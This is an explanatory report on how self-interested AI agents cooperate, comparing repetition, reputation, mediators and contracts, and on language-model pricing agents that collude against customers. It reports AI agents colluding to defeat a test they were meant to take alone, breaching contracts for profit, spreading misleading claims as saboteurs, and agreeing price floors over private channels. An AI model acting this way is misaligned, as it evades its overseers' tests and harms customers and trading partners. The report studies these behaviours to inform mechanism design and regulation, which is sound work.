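Against a partner that returns cooperation, a principal loses 1 or 2 points if its agent cooperates in the last round, and 13 or more if the agent always defects. A principal that expects such partners should therefore worry much less about an agent that is slightly too generous than about one that never cooperates.

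An agent's willingness to cooperate in the last round can even benefit its principal if the other side knows about it in advance. If a selfish partner knows that the agent will play tit-for-tat to the end, its best response is to defect only in round 10, which leaves the principal with 27 points. If the partner knows that the agent will itself defect in round 10, its best response is to defect from round 9, and the principal gets 25. As with the stubborn agent in the battle of the sexes, the principal gains because the other side knows that the agent won't always make the selfish choice.

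In a single round with an unknown partner, there is no such benefit. An agent that cooperates earns its principal 1 or 2 fewer points and the other principal 3 or 4 more, so the principals face a prisoner's dilemma of their own when they choose their agents.

Li and Shirado observed the same conflict in groups of four agents that played a public-goods game for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever model earned most in their basic games, the more cooperative models disappeared and average payoffs fell.

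Some principals care about the other side, and may be well served by an agent that gives up points to help it. But a model's default generosity may not match its principal's, and it can change with the next version. A principal should therefore state how much the agent may give up and for whom, and test whether it complies. Without such limits, an agent may also help the wrong party. The agents in METR's account helped one another defeat OpenAI's test, although OpenAI had wanted them to work alone.

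## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Asking principals to choose more cooperative agents does little when each principal gains by choosing a selfish one. The alternative is to leave the agents selfish and change the rules. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this: playing repeatedly with the same partner, playing with new partners who can see the agent's record, delegating to a mediator, and signing a contract. None of them adds points to the game, and an agent can still play as it would have without them.

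Their prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1: defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a mechanism, defecting gains an agent 1 point whatever the other does.

### Why each mechanism can work

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one. Unlike in Affonso's ten-round games, the agents never know that they are in the last round, so they can't use backward induction. Suppose also that both agents play grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting in every later round. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 3, followed by 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. With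 δ at 0.8, the value in the main experiments, the expected total is 10 for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

In the reputation setting, partners change every round, so the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, and other agents must punish the defector instead. They need a rule that distinguishes unprovoked defections from deserved ones. Under a rule known as standing, everyone starts in good standing, and an agent loses it by defecting against a partner who has it. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest without losing their own standing. To apply the rule, an agent must know which agents its partner defected against and what those agents had done before.

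A mediator plays for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For example, it could cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does.

| With a mediator | Agent 2: delegate | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: delegate | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1: cooperate | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1: defect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

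Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent also delegates. The mediator must cooperate only when both agents delegate. If it also cooperated for a lone delegator, the other agent could defect and get a payoff of 3.

Finally, suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other side 2 points.

| With a contract | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect |
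|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Agent 1: defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent now gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, whatever the other agent does. (If both defect, the payments cancel out.) Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice.

Some other familiar devices can't solve the dilemma. Defecting remains the better choice if the agents only exchange messages, if a third party only gives them advice, or if one agent commits to a fixed action before the other moves.

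### What the theorem promises

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if some combination of actions would give every player more than an equilibrium of the game does, each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium with those higher payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this requires that another round be likely enough. The new equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan is a best response from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The players would therefore carry out the punishments they threaten.

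The reputation version of the result requires agents to see full records. When they see only their partners' own actions, or only recent rounds as in the experiments, Tewolde and colleagues prove the result only for ordinary Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that agents would have no incentive to carry out.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If the other agent always defects, never delegates and refuses to sign anything, an agent can do no better than defect. A mechanism can therefore turn a dilemma into a problem of equilibrium selection. With δ at 0.8, the repeated game is a stag hunt between two strategies:

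| Expected totals | Agent 2: grim trigger | Agent 2: always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: grim trigger | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| Agent 1: always defect | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Grim trigger is the better choice if the partner is at least 25 per cent likely to use it too. If δ is exactly one half, an agent would have to be certain that its partner will use grim trigger, so the threshold derived above is only the point at which cooperation becomes possible.

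Mediators and contracts carry no such risk in this game. An agent that delegates alone, or whose partner refuses to sign, can still get the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. This difference is a reason to expect mediators and contracts to do better than repetition, even though the theorem treats all four mechanisms alike. Reputation should do worst, because it also depends on third parties to punish defection.

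### Six agents in four dilemmas

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They also played a three-player public-goods game, a traveller's dilemma with sums from 2 to 5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20.

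The prompts instructed every agent to maximise its own total points and used neutral labels for the actions. Every combination of agents played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

| Share of the possible gain | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
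|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

The averages follow the order that the risk argument suggests, but they overstate how broadly contracts outperformed the other mechanisms. Contracts and mediators did equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Most of the contracts' lead comes from the public-goods game. A likely reason is that GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and in a three-player game, one player who doesn't delegate can undo the mediator's plan.

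According to a language model's classification of their written reasoning, the agents mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by equilibrium play. Selfish agents cooperated because the rules had put cooperation in their own interest, as game theory predicts.

A higher total doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. Contracts move points between players, so a badly chosen one can leave a player who signs it worse off than with no contract. With contracts in the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had contributed. Both figures varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

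### Why reputation disappointed

The standing rule needs information about partners' earlier partners, yet agents with this information cooperated less than agents without it. The difference was largest in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, when agents saw only their partners' own records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 and then 90 per cent, although a higher chance should also make cooperation easier to sustain. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent following the standing rule wouldn't do this, so the theorem's equilibrium poorly describes how these agents played.

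In the repeated games, cooperation barely changed with the chance of another round. This fits equilibrium analysis only loosely, because all three chances tested were well above one half. A lower chance, such as 30 per cent, would have been a better test because selfish agents should then defect from the start.

### What happens when users switch models

Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to the models that earned most. In this method from evolutionary game theory, strategies that earn more than average become more common. Every model started with the same share of the population. At each step, the researchers multiplied each model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff) and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. A model's average payoff depends on which models it meets, so it changes as the shares change.

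If half the agents in the one-round prisoner's dilemma always cooperate and half always defect, cooperators average 1 point and defectors 2. The defectors' share therefore rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent in one step and eventually approaches 100. In the repeated game with δ at 0.8, if half the agents play grim trigger and half always defect, grim trigger players total 7 points and defectors 6, so grim trigger spreads.

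The models' results followed the same pattern. After 1,000 steps, the share of the possible gain had fallen from 7 to 2 per cent without a mechanism. It had risen to 99 per cent with repetition and to almost 100 per cent with mediators and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues left out reputation because partners change under that mechanism, so there is no payoff for each pair of models.

Cooperation rose during these steps because models that used the mechanisms badly lost their users, not because any model learned to cooperate. GPT-4o, for instance, achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain with mediators. It sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Some models also did well only while they had the right partners. In one public-goods example with contracts, Qwen fell from the second most successful model to the second least successful.

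The outcome also depends on the starting population. In the example with grim trigger, defection takes over if fewer than a quarter of the agents begin as cooperators. Every calculation in the study began with equal shares, so it doesn't show that cooperation would emerge in a market where most agents already defect.

### A different ranking in the stag hunt

Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt as a check, and there the ranking nearly reversed. Without a mechanism, the agents averaged 3.67 points out of the 5 they could get if they all hunted stag. Contracts raised this to 4.33, mediators to 4.71, repetition to 4.79 and the two forms of reputation to 4.89 and 4.96.

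In a stag hunt, a player gains nothing by cheating a partner who hunts stag, so each player mainly needs a reason to expect that the other will hunt stag. A record of past hunts can provide one. A contract can also make hunting stag safe, but the agents first have to design and understand it. GPT-4o and Qwen both averaged 3.53 with contracts, which for Qwen was no better than playing without them. The best mechanism for a social dilemma may therefore be a poor choice for a coordination problem.

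### Agents that write the rules

In the experiments, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, all the agents voted for as many proposals as they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Without the vote, the mechanism would have created a new coordination problem, because two agents who each proposed a sound mediator would have had to agree on which one to use.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. Cooperating was at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did, under 94 per cent of the contracts proposed for the public-goods game and 81 per cent of those for the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles. Claude's contracts succeeded there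 in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

One good proposal was often enough, since the other models could vote for it. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. A weak model could therefore benefit from a stronger model's contract even if it could not write one itself.

### Changing which agents principals choose

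A mechanism can also apply earlier, when principals choose their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, analyse an invented example in which two companies' agents negotiate a deal. Each company chooses an expensive model or a cheap one, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both companies choose cheap models, company 2 adds the tool, and each company gets 3.90. If both chose expensive models and company 2 did not add the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

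Madmon and Tennenholtz use "mediator" for any party that changes the rules of this choice, such as a platform that bans the tool. Under a ban, the companies still choose cheap models, and their payoffs are 4.62 and 3.85. Their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but company 2 loses slightly, so it has a reason to oppose the ban.

A mediator in the narrower sense could leave both companies better off. If both delegated their choice, the mediator would deploy expensive models without the tool. If only one did, the mediator would make the equilibrium choice for that company. But company 1 would gain only 0.01, so it would refuse to delegate if the mediator charged a fee larger than that.

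A promised payment can determine which equilibrium the companies reach without anyone having to pay it. Suppose they must choose between free text and a structured format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose free text, company 1 gets 5 and company 2 gets 3. If both choose the structured format, company 1 gets 3 and company 2 gets 5. A mismatch gives each of them -2. A platform promises company 1 a bonus of 6 if it chooses free text and company 2 chooses the structured format. Free text is then better for company 1 whatever company 2 does, so company 2 also chooses free text and the platform never pays the bonus. This works only if company 2 believes the promise. Company 2 also has no say in the scheme, which gives company 1 its preferred outcome.

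Platforms that control prices or access to tools could impose such rules, but open-source projects usually lack that authority. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention may stifle innovation or take something from one party to help the rest. They suggest that a mediator could be required to make nobody worse off, but the ban on the tool would fail that test.

### A market where contracts did badly

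*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared mechanisms in a simulated market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to barter. It could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. The agents played 200 rounds, and from round 51 Ng and Shen added scripted cheats in stages until there were 16.

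| Mechanism | Honest agents' average total |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Choosing whom to trade with | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

The mediator performed best, and contracts did worse than having no added mechanism. Even without a mechanism, agents in the market traded repeatedly with the same neighbours and remembered how they had behaved, unlike agents in the basic version of Tewolde and colleagues' games. This repetition left less for contracts to improve.

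Contracts also slowed trading. An agent had to propose a contract, wait for a signature and then deliver, while using the mediator took one action per trade and cost nothing. The contract market completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages only. Agents rejected 723 of 4,817 contracts and let another 725 expire. Of the contracts that came due, 21 per cent ended in a breach despite a penalty of 6, though the scripted cheats may account for some of these breaches.

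Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. They then attacked the mediated market with language-model saboteurs, using six successive versions of the prompt. Under the strongest version, the saboteurs told honest agents that their partners were saving better deals for others, and attached this claim to real trades so that it was hard to disprove. This lowered the honest agents' total by 13 per cent, which Ng and Shen take as evidence that mediation is robust. But the first version raised the total by 14 per cent, although it was meant to lower it. If single runs can vary that much, the gap of less than 7 per cent between contracts and messages alone may be due to chance. The collapse in the number of trades is better evidence against these contracts.

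### Who enforces a contract?

In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the simulator collected every payment. In other settings, an agent may expect to breach a contract without paying. A contract deters defection in their prisoner's dilemma only if the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it is more than 1. A payment of 2 therefore has to be collected after more than half of breaches, but a payment of 10 only after more than one in ten.

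Agents often break agreements that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. The agents breached it for extra profit in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, even with cooperative partners. Breaches remained common when the contract was easy to fulfil. Direct instructions or institutional incentives reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but also reduced the agents' payoffs. When prices and deliveries were highly uncertain, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated a contract that benefited both sides.

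The form of the contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model paid coloured chips to cross a board, and sometimes each needed chips that the other held. Without a contract, agents broke an average of 32 per cent of their promises to pay for a partner's later move. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

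| Boards where each player needed the other's chips | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract that software carried out automatically | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language, interpreted by a judge model | 46% |

The judge model also enforced the agreements it recognised, so a lack of enforcement doesn't explain the last result. Agents with a contract in ordinary language tended to treat it as sufficient and turned down trades they still needed.

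On boards where only one player needed help, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's, so a stronger player that understood this would have little reason to sign.

Legal liability is only a partial solution. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that an AI agent is not generally a legal person liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be. Their liability may be enough to deter the principals in a delegation game, but it doesn't stop an agent from making a mistake or following a malicious email, and compensation can't undo every harm.

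Ciliberto and colleagues propose preventing breaches instead. A third party hosts the agent inside a program called the Airlock. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action respects the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof before allowing the action. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send a passport only to the consulate. The Airlock also holds the agency's 300-euro fee and releases it only when the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, so the family can't withhold payment once the work is done.

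Both sides still have to trust the Airlock's software and its description of what each tool does, and they have to write down accurately what they want. Some terms, such as whether a hotel is good enough, depend on the verdict of a model that both sides choose in advance, and the proof doesn't guarantee that this verdict is correct.

### Who trusts the mediator?

A mediator that plays for both agents can also betray one of them. Suppose agent 2 delegates, and agent 1 fears that if it delegates too, the mediator will secretly cooperate for agent 1 while defecting for agent 2. Agent 1 gets 2 if it delegates to an honest mediator, 0 if it delegates to a dishonest one, and 1 if it defects itself. It should delegate only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below one half.

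*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested a dishonest referee in a simulated town where Grok agents belonged to three organisations and could rob or attack each other. The referee was a central host, run by one of the organisations, that checked every action. While the host was honest, it blocked every crime. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents.

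The other agents didn't respond as self-interested players would. They kept sending complaints that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. Principals therefore can't count on their agents to notice a corrupt mediator and stop using it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then replaced the host with a shared record of signed actions that each organisation checked for itself. The same attempts at cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. However, two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and the agents had no way to attack it. Such a record could let principals verify that a mediator followed its published plan. It can show what an agent did and whether a rule allowed it, but not whether a permitted message was misleading.

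### From matrix games to deployment

In small games, researchers can work out exactly what a selfish agent should do, and a model that fails to use a mediator in a game with two actions is unlikely to do better in a complicated market. The percentages from small games are much less likely to carry over to such markets. Tewolde and colleagues' agents knew all the payoffs, could transfer points without loss and could read the mediator's whole plan in two lines. Contracts ranked first in that setting but fifth of eight in Ng and Shen's market, while mediators did well in both.

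The mechanisms were also simpler than many coordination problems require. The mediator received only the number of agents that had delegated and chose the same action for all of them. It could not send two jobs to different servers or alternate between two companies' preferred platforms, though a more flexible mediator could do both.

Tewolde and colleagues also warn that behavior that counts as cooperation in their benchmark may be collusion in practice, and the repetition that helps two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma can also help two sellers keep prices high.

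## Pricing agents that coordinate against customers

Two sellers who both keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Economists usually study such sellers with the Bertrand model, in which each seller sets a price and customers buy from the cheapest.

### Why sellers of identical goods end up charging what they paid

Suppose several sellers each buy a product for 10 and resell it to 100 customers, who will pay up to 20. The cheapest seller gets all the customers, and sellers that tie split them equally. If two sellers both charge 20, each earns 500. A seller that drops its price to 19.99 gets every customer and earns 999, so its rival does better by charging 19.98, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to charge 10 and earn nothing. (If prices must be in whole pennies, they can also settle a penny or two higher.)

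The result is called the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to remove all profit. If the products differ, some customers stay with a seller that charges slightly more, so the equilibrium price is above cost. In that case, researchers call a price supracompetitive only if it is above that equilibrium price.

### When repeated play sustains a high price

Suppose n sellers set prices every round with no known last round, and each values the next round's profit at δ times this round's. If all of them charge 20 in every round, each expects a total discounted profit of (1,000/n)/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts the others earns almost 1,000 in that round, then nothing if the others respond by charging 10 from then on. Charging 20 is therefore at least as profitable as undercutting when 1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

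| Sellers | Each seller's profit per round at a price of 20 | Weight that future profit needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 333 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 200 | 4/5 |
| 8 | 125 | 7/8 |

The figure of 1,000 cancels out, so the threshold is the same for a price of 12 as for a price of 20. The theory doesn't determine which of these prices the sellers will choose, and charging 10 in every round also remains an equilibrium.

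Sellers that change prices often are usually patient enough to collude. For a firm that changes its prices weekly and faces 10 per cent annual interest, the discount factor δ is about 0.998, far above the threshold for eight sellers. Sellers have more difficulty settling on a price and noticing quickly when one of them undercuts it.

### Anthropic's experiment with three to eight agents

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, where each paid the same wholesale price and maximised its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

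An agreed price floor is nonbinding, and in a single round each seller would still gain by undercutting it. In a repeated game, however, talking can determine which of the many possible prices the sellers will keep to.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than agreed floors, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices were above cost, which would better distinguish collusion from competition. It also doesn't report the number of runs or which models it used. It attributes the collusion to the agents' similarity, but repeated interaction could also lead dissimilar agents to collude.

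### Learning algorithms that raised prices

The worry that pricing agents will coordinate against customers is older than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing programs that use Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run value of each price in each situation. After every round, it adjusts one entry using the profit it just earned and the estimated value of the situation that follows. It starts by choosing prices at random and experiments less and less over time. With two sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, each table had 3,375 entries.

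The programs couldn't communicate and were given no information about the market, but their profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the weight on future profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain in their main example fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Threats of punishment would produce this pattern, because they don't deter a seller that gives little weight to future profit.

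One objection is that the programs learned too slowly for this to matter. At typical settings they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Artificial Collusion* adds that the firms would have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule the paper tested did better. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their software so closely. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs, which partly answers the objection about speed.

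Another reply is that high prices may be a mistake. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at a high price because they stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. Customers pay the same whether sellers are mistaken or colluding. But a smarter competitor could undercut mistaken sellers, while it would have a reason not to undercut sellers that punish price cuts. Mistakes don't explain all of Calvano and colleagues' results. In the setting they examined most closely, both programs were playing best responses in about half of the sessions.

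### Language models and their prompts

Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. Each agent was given both prices and its own sales, but wasn't told how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer program.

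Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first also included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts but much higher with the first, which brought profits close to those of a monopolist.

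To test whether the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, Fish and colleagues reset the games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Avoiding a price war is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned one. Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of the paper that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

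### Conditions that weaken collusion

The agents in those pairs were alike, but real competitors often differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent's prompt gave it a long time horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
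| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |

The increase from two sellers to three may partly reflect a lower benchmark, since the competitive price usually falls as more sellers join. Groups of five never managed to collude, although in theory five patient sellers could sustain a high price. Anthropic's larger groups may have colluded because they could talk, but that doesn't explain collusion in the groups that couldn't talk. The difference in model size did not protect customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

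Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A seller could use such an instruction to prevent accidental collusion, but a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to do so.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, who have the strongest incentive to undercut each other. They first paired seven conventional learning algorithms in every combination. Excluding one unusually uncompetitive algorithm, 20 of the 21 pairings ended with prices close to cost.

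Language models that set a price every round after reading the full history, including the other seller's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Models that read only a summary of their own results, and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds, moved close to the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues then changed these features separately in a market where the sellers' products differed. Hiding the other seller's prices and summarising the history reduced prices most, while having the model choose probabilities made little difference by itself. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

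A seller may prefer a language model even if it doesn't lead to collusion. Over 2,000 rounds, the agents that read summaries took 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit against four conventional algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. But agents that try to keep prices high can lose out. One conventional algorithm that took its rival's prices into account priced just below such an agent and took 71 per cent of the profit.

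### Games that an intermediary cannot rig

Sellers could also hand their pricing to a shared platform. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) examines which games still have a single outcome when players can delegate to an intermediary that coordinates them. The paper makes no assumption about the intermediary's goals.

A weak intermediary can't punish anyone who refuses to delegate. The outcomes it can sustain are coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain on average by opting out and committing to a fixed action while the others carry on as planned. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, by contrast, players can reconsider after receiving their advice.

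This difference is enough to allow high prices. Suppose an intermediary chooses one price at random for both sellers in the example above:

| Price for both sellers | Probability | Each seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/4 | 500 |
| 15 | 1/4 | 250 |
| 12.50 | 1/2 | 125 |

Each seller that uses the intermediary makes an average profit of 250. A seller that opts out must set its price without knowing which one the intermediary will choose. If it charges just under 20, it makes almost 1,000 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. A price just under 15 earns it almost 500 half the time, and a price just under 12.50 earns it almost 250 every time. All three average slightly less than 250, so neither seller opts out, and customers pay an average of 15 for something that costs the sellers 10. The scheme would fail if the sellers learned the price before deciding, because each would undercut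 it by a penny.

A strong intermediary can also direct the remaining players to punish anyone who leaves. Like readable programs, it can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its threat point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weak intermediary can't prevent mutual defection, but a strong one can sustain mutual cooperation.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that even a strong intermediary is powerless in exactly one class of games, which they call enforcement games. After suitable rescaling of the payoffs, these games have a combination of actions with three properties:

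- Every player gets zero.
- Each player can guarantee at least zero by playing its own part, whatever the others do.
- In every other combination, the payoffs add up to less than zero.

If an intermediary proposed anything else, the average total would be negative, so at least one player would expect less than zero. That player could guarantee zero alone and would therefore refuse.

In one example, two drivers can each pay 10 to park or risk a fine. An inspector walks around a circular road from a random starting point and fines only the first unpaid car. If there are ten parking spots, a non-payer who parks just after another non-payer on the inspector's route has only a one in ten chance of being fined. The fine would therefore have to be above 100 for paying to be the better choice whatever the other driver does.

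A fine above 20 is enough to create an enforcement game. If either driver doesn't pay, someone is certain to be fined, and the drivers together lose more than the 20 they would have spent in total if both had paid. At least one of them would have done better by paying, so no intermediary could persuade both to accept the plan.

For weak intermediaries there is a similar test. Let a\* be the intended combination of actions and a any other combination. Then a\* is the only coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when there are positive weights γᵢ for which

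Σ γᵢ [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ\*, a₋ᵢ)] < 0

for every such a. The bracket compares player i's payoff in a with what it would get by switching to its part of a\* while the others stayed put. The Bertrand game fails this test. A seller that charges 10 earns nothing whatever its rival does, while two sellers that charge 20 earn 500 each, so the sum is positive for any weights.

A fine could change this. Suppose whenever any sellers charged more than 10, a regulator picked one of those sellers at random and fined it slightly more than 1,000. The sellers' total profit would then be negative unless everyone charged 10, and a seller that charged 10 could never lose money. This is an enforcement game for any number of sellers, although at most one of them pays a fine. But regulators rarely know sellers' costs, and a real firm needs a margin to cover rent and wages.

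In some games, a weak intermediary cannot change the outcome even when there is no fine. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 1, which is split in proportion to what each spends. In equilibrium each spends 1/4, although both would gain if both spent less. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that this is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. They prove the same for any two-player contest that always awards the whole prize and has an equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing only its own action.

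### Competition law in 2026

Whether pricing is legal depends mostly on whether competitors agreed, not on whether the price is high. California's *AB 325*, in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids using or supplying a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement or conspiracy that restrains trade. Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability*, a law firm's guide, says the term covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or align prices. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a violation requires either a conspiracy or price coercion.

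Two sellers therefore don't break this rule if their agents arrive at a high price independently and nobody has been coerced. If both sellers use the same model and feed it each other's prices, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but a customer who sued them for conspiring would still have to show an agreement.

The law makes it easier to bring such a case. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint has to make an agreement plausible but no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. The customer must still prove the agreement later.

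In the UK, the prohibition also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Responding to competitors' public prices does not by itself count as a concerted practice. The Competition and Markets Authority set out its view of the risks in its March 2026 post *AI and collusion*. According to the law firm Bristows, these include classic collusion and "hub and spoke" arrangements, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports that the authority advises firms to keep competitively sensitive information out of their pricing algorithms and to be careful about using the same tool as a competitor.

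Two days before the post, the authority announced an investigation of Hilton, IHG and Marriott. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, it suspects the hotel chains of sharing sensitive information through a tool run by CoStar, a data company also under investigation. Because the case concerns a suspected exchange of information, it may not settle how competition law applies when separate agents only watch public prices.

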